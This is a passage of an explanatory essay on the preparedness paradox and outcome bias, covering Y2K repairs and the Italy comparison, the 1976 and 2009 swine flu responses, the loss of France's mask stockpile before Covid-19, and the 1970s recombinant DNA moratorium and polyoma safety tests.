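Quiggin's most interesting argument uses evidence from 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year and their computers first had to handle dates in 2000. Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many afterwards. Nobody had reported a critical system failure, so Quiggin's best estimate of the number in 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs.

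The absence of critical failures in 1999 did not rule out a few in 2000. If the expected number in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and by Gartner's proportions five or six more would have followed. But Quiggin was right that the quiet year made hundreds of critical failures in 2000 very unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about whether the work organisations had already done by 1999 was needed. Some of those that came through the change of financial year were poorly prepared, as Quiggin notes, but the largest had been repairing their systems for years.

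Both sides give similar reasons why so few managers chose to wait. According to Quiggin, a manager who argued for waiting would gain little if waiting saved money and would take the blame if a system failed. A manager who ordered a full repair ran almost no risk, because people could credit the repair if January passed without failures. Koskinen said that no head of a company with a major failure could have told people, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right." Managers who expect to be judged this way have a reason to spend too much on precautions, even if the public later mocks them for it.

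### Comparing countries

Critics of the repairs often point to countries that spent little and had few problems. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* named Russia, China and small African nations as examples. Italy is a better test, because computers were widely used there. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, about four years after American federal agencies began coordinated work. The body's head, Enrico Bettinelli, estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and several other countries for five weeks around the new year.

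| | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1999 | $34 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Telephone lines | 172 million | 26 million |
| Spending per line | about $195 | about $97 |
| Examples of reported failures | Loss of satellite intelligence data; $50 million in Medicare payments a day late; minor faults at airports and power plants | Date errors in the Naples and Venice courts; 1999 data erased at a court in Bari; faults in 20 small-town governments |

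The spending figures come from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which used telephone lines as a substitute because it had no count of each country's computers. American spending in 1999 was almost 14 times Italy's, but only twice as high per line. The Center used this adjustment to answer critics who said that countries had got the same result at very different prices. However, Italy did most of its work in 1999. Americans spent $100 billion over the whole period, or about $580 a line, so if Italy spent little before 1999, the gap per line was closer to six to one.

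Fault counts mostly reflect how carefully each country looked, so they do not help settle the dispute. Sweden had the highest adjusted spending of the 50 countries in the comparison, at $318 per line, and reported 87 faults. Japan, which had an exhaustive reporting system, found 47. Bulgaria spent $2 per line, and the Senate committee listed only one fault there, an interruption to internet servers. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the committee, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems.

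The comparison is still useful for large failures, because Italy could not have hidden a week without banks or electricity, and no such outage occurred. This surprised people who had worked on the repairs. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, says in *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse* that they had expected "some significant blowouts". Forecasters had been wrong about rich countries too. Early in 1999, The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported a forecast that a critical system would fail at half of Japan's companies. Four main explanations could account for the mild outcome in countries that started repairs late.

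Countries that started late may have inherited fixes from abroad. Once a software company had corrected a product for American customers, Italian customers could have the correction too. Motorola's $225 million Y2K budget paid for help to its Asian suppliers and for overtime that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over New Year. Quiggin objects that inheriting fixes makes no sense if, as the official account had it, somebody needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. His objection is a good one against what people believed in 1998, but early testing showed that many devices did not need checking. For example, engineers who had feared that lifts would stop spent about a year establishing that they would not, so everyone else could leave their lifts alone. Still, foreign suppliers could not correct software that an Italian bank or ministry had written for itself.

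Less dependence on computers explains much of why poorer countries had little trouble. Koskinen said that many of their power and telephone systems were analogue, with gauges instead of digital displays. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, conceded that Pentagon analysts may have assumed that the rest of the world worked as the United States did. The Ekibastuz-2 power station in Kazakhstan had no money to replace its faulty computers, so from 1 January its staff ran it by hand, with 250 devices to control at each power unit. Going without repair meant a great deal of extra work there, but it did not cause a blackout. Quiggin accepts that poor countries with few computers may have been less vulnerable, but calls the same claim absurd for Italy. Quiggin adds that, on the standard account, the countries with the oldest machines and programs should have suffered most.

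The falling price of repairs better explains Italy's low spending. In 1996, correcting a line of code cost $1 to $2, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead, according to the Cooperation Center, automated tools cut it to a few cents. Repairing a program of a million lines would have cost at least $1 million in 1996, but only some tens of thousands of dollars for anyone who waited for the tools. Italy may therefore have spent half as much per telephone line in 1999 and still done just as much repair, though nobody seems to have measured how much it did. The Senate committee also found that many countries had simply turned their computers' clocks back, which only postponed the problem.

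Quiggin asks why Australia did not copy Italy, if waiting was so much cheaper. Waiting might have been a good bet for a medium-sized country. It would not have worked for everyone, because the repair tools became cheap and accurate after early starters had paid to develop them. It would also not have suited the largest organisations. American federal agencies began coordinated work in 1995 and were still repairing systems in mid-1999, and Koskinen believed the big banks would never have finished if they had waited until then.

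Finally, repair after failure was often quick. The chocolate maker Godiva lost all its systems, including the cash registers in its New York shop, and had them working again within three hours. In Mongolia, railway ticket counters failed on 3 January and staff fixed them the same day. Fixing systems after they fail works only when a failure is obvious and its effects are easy to undo. The error in the Down's syndrome tests met neither condition, and waiting for a breakdown would not have caught it.

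Italy did take precautions, though late and cheaply, so its quiet January shows little about what would have happened without any repairs. It is better evidence of how much repair was enough. Much of what the richest English-speaking countries spent beyond Italy's level probably did not visibly reduce disruption, although some of it produced the tools and knowledge that made Italy's approach possible.

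### Which repairs were worth making

The need for repair varied by type of system. Large financial and government systems needed it. Banks, payrolls and benefit offices calculate with dates all day, their programs ran to millions of lines, and many would have failed within days of each other, leaving too few programmers to fix them. Quiggin accepted in *Y2K*, a quarter of a century after the event, that the effort had been a success for programmers in big organisations whose critical systems relied on correct dates. The remaining disagreement is over how bad the damage would have been, and the Cooperation Center admitted that nobody will ever know the full extent of the threat.

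Warnings about embedded chips were mostly a false alarm. In late 1998 and early 1999, the Senate committee heard that 2% to 3% of the chips would fail, but by the last quarter of 1999 testing had lowered the forecast to 0.001%. Koskinen put the number of chips in use at 30 billion to 50 billion, so the forecast fell from at least 600 million faulty chips to at most 500,000.

Quiggin had a good reason to doubt the higher figure, even without testing any devices. A device loses the date when its power fails or somebody changes its battery, so a device that could not work without the right date would already have failed. But this argument did not cover the computers that controlled the chips. According to Koskinen, the chips in runway lights did not depend on the date, but the control system that switched the lights did. The faults in the Swedish reactor and the Chrysler plant were probably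 of this kind. It was worth searching for such faults, but not worth checking microwave ovens, as staff at Quiggin's own government agency were told to do.

Small organisations could usually wait. The White House's Y2K council reported surveys in which more than 70% of companies said they had had Y2K faults before 2000, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin reasonably takes this as evidence that fixing things when they broke had worked. The Senate committee later listed failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain and more than 15% of small businesses in France, though it could not verify these figures. If a firm has a 15% chance of a failure, a check certain to prevent it is worth buying only if it costs less than 15% of the cost of the failure. For a minor fault, such as a cash register printing 1900 on receipts, that is very little money.

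Free updates easily met this test. Some American shops had not installed a free update to their card-payment software, and their customers faced duplicate charges. A small organisation whose errors could cause unnoticed harm, such as a medical laboratory, also had good reason to check in advance.

Whether a repair was reasonable depended on when people decided on it. In 1997, nobody could know which equipment was safe without checking it. In mid-1999, the American chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure naming the systems at risk in chemical plants. A plant manager who replaced everything after reading it had much less excuse than one who had done so two years earlier. Any mistake lay in continuing to spend money on equipment after tests had shown it to be safe.

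### How people remember it

By 6 January 2000, some people were already dismissing the repairs, claiming that the bug had never existed and that consultants had invented the scare, according to *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000). In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist Arthur (2000) imagined a medieval town that hired rat preventers before the year 1000. No rats came, and the town's leaders complained that they had spent a lot of money on rats that did not exist.

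At first, most Americans credited the repairs. In a CBS News poll of 707 adults on 2 January 2000, 63% said the lack of problems was due to the time and effort spent on repairs, while 32% said the problems had not been serious to begin with. When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 or over in January 2024 to choose between two descriptions, 68% chose "an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources", 14% chose "a serious problem which was effectively managed", and 18% were unsure.

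The two results are not strictly comparable. CBS News interviewed people by telephone and asked why there had been so few problems. YouGov surveyed an online panel, some of whose members were five years old in 1999. It offered no answer for people who thought Y2K was a serious problem but that too much was spent on it, so they would have had to choose between two answers that each matched only part of their view. These differences can hardly explain all of the change from 63% to 14%, but the true shift in opinion may have been considerably smaller.

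People's worries beforehand may have shaped how they interpreted the quiet January. In the YouGov survey, 25% of those who remembered being concerned about Y2K said it had been a serious problem that was managed well, compared with 9% of those who had not been concerned. The arithmetic of non-events predicts this difference. But the respondents were recalling their concern after 24 years, and people who now think the danger was real may be more likely to remember having worried.

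Even so, more of YouGov's respondents approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem. Like the winners in the raffle experiment, many Americans seem to regard the Y2K repairs as a waste of money without blaming those who spent it. Neither survey can show when opinion changed, or whether people gradually forgot the repairs or heard others mock them.

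## Influenza scares and the French mask stockpile

The Y2K date problem was over by the time most Americans came to regard the repairs as a waste, and their opinion could do little harm. Influenza keeps coming back, so judging the response to one outbreak an overreaction may weaken protection against the next. Three linked episodes help test whether it does: an American vaccination campaign in 1976, the H1N1 pandemic of 2009, and the French state's stock of face masks, which fell from about 1.7 billion in 2009 to about 100 million just before Covid-19.

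### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, came down with influenza. One of them left his sickbed for a forced march, collapsed and died. Harvey Fineberg, a public health specialist who later investigated the episode, told WNYC Studios that the virus was a swine flu of the type that caused the 1918–19 pandemic. According to Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009), nobody had seen swine flu in humans since the 1920s, so few people under 50 could have had any immunity.

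Officials did not know whether the virus would spread beyond the base, but they feared a repeat of 1918, and President Gerald Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine (Neustadt and Fineberg, *The Swine Flu Affair*, 1978), and the disease never reappeared.

Doctors linked the vaccine with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyses people and sometimes kills them, and the government stopped the campaign in December. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimates the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or some 400 cases.

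It is easier to explain why no pandemic came than why the Y2K bug caused so little disruption in January 2000. Fewer than one American in five had the vaccine, which is too few to stop a new influenza virus, and countries that vaccinated nobody escaped as well. The campaign therefore averted nothing, and the hazard was much smaller than officials had feared. Whether they were wrong to act is a separate question. In 1977 Joseph Califano, the new health secretary, asked Fineberg and Richard Neustadt of Harvard to examine it.

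Neustadt and Fineberg criticised specialists for being too sure of theories built on little evidence, and officials for deciding more than they had to. Manufacturers needed months to produce a vaccine, so in March 1976 the government had to decide quickly whether to order one, but it could have waited to decide whether to inject people with it. Announcing both decisions at once made later evidence hard to use. The southern hemisphere's winter then passed without an outbreak, and the vaccine could not have been the reason because nobody had yet received it.

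Officials who opposed waiting made a serious objection, that influenza might spread faster than clinics could vaccinate people. This was a reason to store the vaccine near the people who would need it, but it does not explain why the plan had no date for a review. Congress's auditors made one major recommendation, that officials set points at which to formally reconsider any decision based on very little scientific data. Neustadt and Fineberg take this up in their closing chapter, *Reflections*.

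Califano commissioned the study because the campaign had gone badly, so hindsight may have made its criticisms harsher. But this recommendation would have been equally sound if an epidemic had come, because a government with stockpiled vaccine and a date for reviewing the evidence would have started the injections.

### The mild pandemic of 2009

People still cited the 1976 swine flu response when another swine flu virus, H1N1, spread from Mexico in the spring of 2009. *Flu's Fine Line* called the earlier response "overwrought" and raised the question of whether the government would repeat its mistakes. Despite the earlier campaign's bad reputation, the United States vaccinated tens of millions of people that winter.

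The World Health Organization issued an alert on 24 April 2009 and declared an influenza pandemic on 11 June. Many governments had already signed contracts for pandemic vaccines. France ordered 94 million doses, enough for two doses each for 47 million people. One dose turned out to be enough for most adults, and fewer than one person in ten was vaccinated. In January 2010 the government cancelled 50 million doses.

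The pandemic killed far fewer people than planners had feared, though the number is uncertain. Troy's *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* cites the WHO's figure of 18,500 deaths worldwide and the CDC's estimate of 8,870 to 18,300 in the United States alone. Americans are less than 5% of the world's population, so the WHO's figure, which included only laboratory-confirmed deaths, must have been far too low. In 2012 a team led by the CDC estimated the worldwide total at about 284,500. That is roughly the toll of an ordinary influenza season, but most of the dead were under 65.

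In June 2010, before better figures were available, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of legislators from national parliaments, accused the WHO and European governments of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. It also objected that the WHO had kept secret the names of its expert advisers, some of whom might have had ties to vaccine makers.

Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed rigid planning. According to Inside Story, they argued that the WHO had quietly stopped requiring that a pandemic cause severe disease, just before a virus appeared that met only the looser definition. This criticism would have been fair regardless of how many people died. If declaring a pandemic triggers vaccine contracts, and the definition ignores severity, governments will pay the same for a mild virus as for a deadly one.

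The WHO appointed a committee, chaired by Fineberg, to review its conduct. In its 2011 report, the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. It accepted that the WHO should have measured severity better and should not have kept its advisers' names secret. It also held that critics could fairly judge officials only on what those officials knew at the time, and it warned that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic. A committee appointed by the WHO was not the most independent judge, but it did criticise the organisation.

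### How France's masks disappeared

France had begun stockpiling masks in the mid-2000s, when planners feared the deadlier H5N1 bird flu. They aimed for a billion surgical masks for patients and their households, and a billion FFP2 masks for health workers and other exposed staff. Surgical masks mainly stop the wearer from infecting others, while FFP2 masks fit tightly and filter the air the wearer breathes.

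Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister from 2007 to 2010, kept up this policy and ordered more masks during the H1N1 pandemic. When the virus proved mild, politicians and the press ridiculed her for the expense. Both houses of parliament held inquiries. According to the transcript of the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), police questioned her chief of staff, though nothing came of it.

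Ten years later both houses investigated why France had run out of masks. The deputies' findings appear in Borowczyk and Ciotti (2020), in *Rapport d’information*, and the senators' in Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet (2020), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête*. Their figures, with one for April 2010 from Didier Houssin, who was then director general of health, give this history:

| Date | Usable surgical masks (millions) | FFP2 masks (millions) |
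|---|---|---|
| 2009 | about 1,000 | about 700 |
| April 2010 | 1,000 | 700 |
| End of 2011 | 933 | about 530 |
| End of 2012 | 730 | 483 |
| End of 2013 | 730 | 380 |
| End of 2014 | 758 | 308 |
| End of 2015 | 734 | 76 |
| End of 2016 | 755 | 0.7 |
| End of 2017 | 754 | 0.7 |
| End of 2018 | 122 | 0.04 |
| End of 2019 | 97 | 0.0003 |
| February 2020 | 162 | under 1 |

The FFP2 figure for 2011 adds back the 47 million masks that the stockpile's managers destroyed in 2012. Bachelot told the deputies that she had left 2.2 billion masks, not 1.7 billion, because she had added 500 million. The later counts fit the lower number, since France had about 1.46 billion masks of both kinds at the end of 2011 and had destroyed 226 million that year, for a total of about 1.7 billion.

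From 2012 onwards, the FFP2 stock fell each year by almost exactly the number of expired masks destroyed. The state had placed its last order in July 2009 and received the last deliveries at the end of 2011. The surgical stock, by contrast, lost about 200 million masks in 2012, held steady for five years, and collapsed in 2018.

### Whether ridicule was the cause

Houssin has no doubt that the criticism did great damage. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Didier Houssin* (2020), he said that officials had expected congratulations for limiting deaths and instead faced attacks for spending too much. Asked why the masks had disappeared, he put these attacks first, followed by scientific doubt about masks, budgets, and the constant pressure of other health emergencies.

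Others agreed with him. Xavier Bertrand, Bachelot's successor, told the deputies that people felt the government had overdone it at great cost, and that it was time to save money. Francis Delon, who headed the government's defence and security secretariat from 2004 to 2014, said ministers came to see doing too little as less politically risky than doing too much. Bachelot said she could understand if the mockery had frightened her successors, though she declined to judge them.

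These four had worked inside the government, but each had a reason to blame the mockers. Bachelot and Houssin had been mocked themselves. Bertrand was minister when officials suspended the buying of FFP2 masks, and Delon's secretariat wrote the document that officials later cited as their reason for never resuming it. The people in charge when the stock ran down gave other explanations.

France continued to prepare for a pandemic after 2010. If ridicule had been the main cause, it should have retreated quickly and on all fronts. The government updated its influenza plan in 2011 and held another pandemic exercise in 2013, and its defence white paper that year still listed a new and deadly pandemic among the threats to the country. Houssin's successor, in office from 2011 to 2013, told the Assemblée nationale that the target of a billion surgical masks had not changed and that he had ordered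 100 million.

The end of FFP2 buying fits the theory better because of its timing. In January 2012 the health directorate proposed to buy none until 2014, and Bertrand's office agreed in March. But the directorate also had ordinary reasons to pause. It still had about 500 million of the masks, and users had returned all but 48 million of the 180 million that the state handed out during the H1N1 pandemic. In July 2011, an expert council had advised keeping FFP2 masks mainly for health workers and others at high risk. Given this evidence, a pause would have been sensible even if nobody had mocked Bachelot.

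The more damaging decision was not to resume. In May 2013 Delon's secretariat issued guidance that employers should decide whether to stock masks for their staff. The health directorate took this to cover hospitals and concluded that the state no longer needed FFP2 masks for health workers. Delon told the deputies that the guidance had never applied to the health sector. The expert council had also recommended keeping FFP2 masks in the state's stock.

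Deroche and colleagues go too far in calling the guidance a shaky justification that officials invented afterwards. Borowczyk and Ciotti cite a letter from July 2013 in which the directorate already said that the guidance would probably change the size of the stockpile and affected the renewal of FFP2 masks. The officials seem to have misread the guidance at the time.

Representatives of private hospitals, care homes, laboratories, family doctors and pharmacists all said that nobody had told them they were now responsible for stocking masks. The head of the private hospitals' federation said that a clinic could have bought 50,000 masks for €50,000 and would have done so if it had known. No one checked how many masks hospitals held. In February 2020, hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply.

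Budget pressure is the hardest rival explanation to separate from ridicule, because Bachelot's critics were complaining about the cost. Bertrand himself said of the masks that "everything is a question of money, from start to finish". The value of the whole emergency stockpile, which also included drugs and vaccines, fell from €992 million at the end of 2010 to €472 million at the end of 2014. But the agencies that merged into Santé publique France, the national public health agency, also lost about 20% of their staff from 2010. They included the institutes for disease surveillance and health education, which had not bought the masks. Mockery may have made the stockpile an easier place to save money, but the state was cutting public health spending anyway.

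The surgical mask stock collapsed in 2018 for a separate, well-documented reason. Most of the masks dated from 2003 to 2006 and had no expiry date. François Bourdillon, who took over the stockpile in 2016, told the Assemblée nationale that he and his colleagues had wondered whether masks more than ten years old still worked. A 2014 standard had added a limit on bacteria, but officials did not have the masks tested until 2018. The samples failed a Belgian laboratory's tests, several because they were hard to breathe through or filtered bacteria poorly. Santé publique France wrote off 613 million masks.

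Jérôme Salomon, the director general of health, responded by ordering 50 million masks, with another 50 million if there was money left over from buying vaccines. The first 50 million would not replace the 63 million that were about to expire. The directorate had already decided in June, before the test results, that a billion masks were no longer justified. It wanted a small "buffer" stock and manufacturers who could deliver more in a crisis.

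Nothing in the officials' published correspondence suggests that they remembered the mockery of 2010. In February 2019 Salomon asked Bourdillon to reword an expert report that implied the state should hold a billion masks. He said he worried that readers would ask why the agency did not have them, and that hurried decisions could cause budget trouble. An official who feared another scandal about overstocking would have had no reason to worry about looking underprepared.

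Bourdillon suspected another cause. He said that many of those involved did not really believe masks were useful for the general population (*L’ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n’aient pas cru*, Le Quotidien du Médecin).

Ridicule probably helped to end the buying of FFP2 masks by making politicians less willing to defend the expense, but it explains little of the loss of surgical masks. The size of its effect cannot be measured, because no otherwise similar country bought as many masks in 2009 without being mocked for it. Houssin noted that other countries also ran short in 2020, so a country could neglect its stockpile without a controversy like the Bachelot affair.

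The quiet years may also have made France overconfident. Borowczyk and Ciotti argue that, after getting through a series of health crises, the country wrongly came to believe it was still well equipped. This is almost the reverse of the preparedness paradox, because people credited the precautions with success and so did not notice them wearing out. When Bachelot was minister, her chief of staff received regular reports on the stock. According to Deroche and colleagues, the first of the two ministers who held office between 2012 and January 2020 never learned in office that the stock had almost vanished, and the second, Agnès Buzyn, learned only on 24 January 2020. The neglect was probably made worse by terrorism, which took up much of the government's attention from 2015. A reorganisation in 2016 probably added to it, when the agency that had run the stockpile, with about 30 staff, became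 part of an organisation of some 600.

### What the shortage of 2020 can prove

When Covid-19 arrived, France ordered 1.1 million FFP2 masks on 30 January 2020 and 28.4 million more on 7 February. Together, these orders came to less than a third of the 93 million that health workers had received in 2009–10. From March the government bought billions of masks, at up to 30 times the usual price, but for weeks many doctors, nurses and carers lacked proper protection.

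Politicians also changed their opinion of Bachelot. Bertrand told the deputies that people had vilified her unjustly, "including in this assembly". Jean-Pierre Door, who had drafted the report of the 2010 inquiry into the H1N1 response, now praised the influenza plan and its large stocks of masks. Within ten years, parliament had held inquiries into why ministers had bought too much and later into why they had bought too little.

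The shortage does show that a respiratory pandemic can cut off the supply of masks just when every country wants them. Bachelot had given this risk as the reason for buying early, and the plan for a small buffer stock depended on supply continuing. The shortage is useful evidence for anyone deciding how many masks to hold now.

The shortage does not show that France was right to buy what it did in 2009. The vaccines were useless against a coronavirus, and even with a five-year shelf life, an FFP2 mask delivered at the end of 2011 would have expired by the end of 2016. France would have had FFP2 masks in 2020 only if later governments had kept replacing them, and each replacement would have been a separate decision with its own costs and odds. Treating Covid-19 as proof that the 2009 purchase was wise is outcome bias, the same error made by those who treated the mild course of H1N1 as proof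 that it was foolish.

Bachelot defended the purchases to the deputies by saying that public health allows no half-choices and requires maximum prevention. That rule would justify a purchase of any size, though it looks wise after a disaster. A minister who followed it would have no way to decide that two billion masks are enough, or that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

If the coronavirus had never left Wuhan, nobody would have held an inquiry into the 2018 order for 50 million masks, and some people might have praised Salomon for ending an expensive practice. The order would still have been just as poor a decision, and there was enough evidence to say so at the time. The expert report that Santé publique France received in August 2018, and that Salomon later asked Bourdillon to reword, estimated that an influenza pandemic reaching 30% of the population would cause illness in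 20 million households, each needing a box of 50 masks. A stock of 100 million masks would have supplied two million households.

The rest had to come from manufacturers, and officials had good reason to doubt that they would supply it. In the mid-2000s China's health minister had warned Bertrand that French orders would have to wait if an epidemic struck China. In 2011 the expert council had advised the government to find out how much manufacturers could supply when the whole world was buying. The directorate did not ask the industry until October 2018, the month it set its low order. The one company that replied said it could make 8.2 million masks a month in an emergency, after 12 weeks' notice, and could send France only 15% of them, or about 1.2 million a month. At that rate a billion masks would take almost 70 years. The directorate nevertheless confirmed a target of 100 million in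 September 2019.

Deroche and colleagues judge these choices in the same way and conclude that they were open to challenge when officials made them. They base this on what was in the files before January 2020, although nobody would have opened those files without the pandemic.

Luck also affected how bad the shortage was. Santé publique France had destroyed about 250 million of the condemned surgical masks by September 2019, when a fire at the Lubrizol chemical plant in Rouen interrupted work at the nearby incinerator. About 360 million masks survived. When supplies ran out, the government had them tested and released some for use outside hospitals. The decision to run down the stock was no better because a fire happened to make the shortage less severe.

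## Recombinant DNA and the ozone layer: judging by evidence other than the outcome

The disputes over Y2K repairs and face masks have lasted because people had little evidence besides the outcome and some rough comparisons between countries. In two other cases scientists found better evidence. During the 1970s biologists restricted their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms, and then tested whether those experiments were dangerous. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and atmospheric scientists later calculated what would have happened without the agreement. No recombinant DNA laboratory caused an epidemic, and the ozone layer did not collapse. Yet the hazard from recombinant DNA turned out to be very small, while the hazard from ozone loss turned out to be enormous.

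### A pause before the evidence

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that in December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford, began work to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, the instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and gave up the experiment.

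Nobody had evidence that recombinant DNA had harmed anyone, but there were reasons to worry. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the late 1970s, lists several in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Early polio vaccine came from monkey cells that often carried the virus SV40, and a survey in 1961–62 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine. Many of the biologists entering the field had little training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with a cotton plug for protection. One NIH building was a memorial to scientists who had died of diseases they caught during their research.

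In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, mainly those that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that used DNA from tumour viruses. They also asked the NIH to run experiments to measure the hazards. According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), scientists universally observed the moratorium.

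About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They had few facts to go on, and the experiments that could have supplied more were on hold. One working group sorted experiments by level of hazard. Its highest class included all "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts random pieces of an animal's DNA into bacteria without knowing what the pieces contain.

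The biologist Sydney Brenner asked the audience whether anyone believed that the work carried "absolutely no hazard". Nobody could honestly have said yes, but driving to the conference carried some hazard too, so the question gave no guidance on how strict the rules should be. Brenner helped more by championing biological containment. Researchers would not rely only on sealed rooms, but would also use bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

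On the last morning the participants approved a provisional statement that research should go ahead with safeguards matched to the estimated risk, and that some experiments should still wait. About four people voted against it, including Watson.

The NIH turned the statement into guidelines, which Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, they set out four levels of laboratory, from a simple one for work with harmless organisms to one with airlocks and protective clothing for dangerous germs. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH grants. Meanwhile, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated the research at Harvard and MIT in heated hearings, and members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate it, none of which became law.

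### Testing the hazard directly

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led the best-known test of the danger. They chose polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice very easily. An infected mouse makes antibodies, so a blood test would detect an infection that caused no symptoms. If gene splicing could turn a gut bacterium into a carrier of tumour viruses, bacteria containing polyoma DNA should infect mice with the virus.

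The team put the viral DNA into weakened *E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. The team reported in *Science* in March 1979 that polyoma DNA was far less infectious inside the bacteria than in the virus itself.

Rowe and Martin's experiment was much better evidence than the absence of an epidemic. While the guidelines were in force, the lack of an epidemic could have meant either that recombinant bacteria were harmless or that containment was keeping them in. Rowe and Martin deliberately exposed animals to the bacteria, so containment could not explain their result.

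The safety record was also still short. By about 1978 scientists had completed some 250 investigations with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. If one such investigation in a thousand had been dangerous, the chance of seeing no harm in 250 would still have been about 78%. The NIH nevertheless eased the rules for *E. coli* in January 1979 after, according to the National Library of Medicine, no such experiments had produced harmful side-effects. The absence of harm would have been a weak reason to ease them on its own.

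In another set of tests, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), whose team again included Rowe and Martin, gave animals polyoma DNA on its own, outside the bacteria. *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* reports that injected DNA infected mice at doses of between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram, although it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. Animals that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times the infective dose by injection, did not become infected. So swallowing the DNA posed little risk to a laboratory worker, and pricking a finger with a needle carrying it posed much less risk than doing so with the virus, which researchers had been handling for years.

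*Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979), however, reports that cutting the viral DNA in one region made it much better at causing tumours in newborn hamsters. Gene splicing involves cutting DNA, so researchers could not assume that a piece of a virus was always safer than the whole.

The historian Susan Wright has accused the scientists of designing the tests to reassure the public. Grist quotes a transcript of a planning meeting, where one scientist said that using known pathogens made more sense scientifically but went "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". These remarks are damaging because a test its designers expect to pass is weaker evidence than one they think might fail. The remarks matter most for the fear that new genes could turn *E. coli* into an epidemic germ, which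 the polyoma tests did not address.

According to Grist, Wright also charges that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. The claim about publication is wrong, at least for the hamster work. The paper on cut DNA appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the NIH team published its tumour tests of recombinant DNA in *Science* in September 1979.

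The fear of an epidemic germ faded for other reasons. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn E. coli K-12 into a dangerous gut germ by accident. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and specialists in infectious disease agreed that it could not colonise a normal intestine.

Researchers also learned that genes in animals and other higher organisms contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out before using the gene. Bacteria lack the machinery for this, so a random piece of human DNA in *E. coli* will seldom produce a working human protein. That removed much of the reason for treating shotgun experiments as the most dangerous. Biologists also found that species exchange DNA in nature, so many of the combinations that had seemed new were probably not new.

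The combined evidence settled the question of safety for ordinary experiments with K-12, but it did not show that every possible recombinant organism is safe. For example, Rowe and Martin never tested putting a toxin gene into a germ already adapted to people.

In 1995, Berg and Singer cited "literally millions of experiments" without incident, most of them probably done after the strict rules had ended. By the earlier arithmetic, this later record is strong evidence because the precaution was mostly absent. If one experiment in a million caused harm, the chance of three million harmless ones would be about 5%.

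### Was the caution a mistake?

Watson came to see the moratorium on recombinant DNA research as a mistake. In an account in the magazine Distillations, he calls it "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". He also wrote *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly* (1978) and *Let Us Stop Regulating DNA Research* (1979). At a public meeting in March 1977, Berg defended the moratorium as right for its time and place.

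Watson's verdict was not simply hindsight, because he had called for ending the moratorium without categorical restrictions on the second day at Asilomar, long before the polyoma tests. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that Watson and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory. But Watson had signed the 1974 letter, and Maxine Singer, one of the conference's organisers, immediately asked what had changed in six months. Watson had also been stricter at a 1973 meeting on laboratory hazards. When a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer, Watson refused to accept them so easily, since the dead might include people with no connection to the research.

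Berg and Singer concede that their opponents, who said in 1975 that recombinant DNA posed no risk, were right. Those opponents were relying on intuition and expertise. Berg and Singer defend the decision, and with it their own work, on the grounds that scientists had very little data and that the rules were strict at first but could loosen as knowledge grew.

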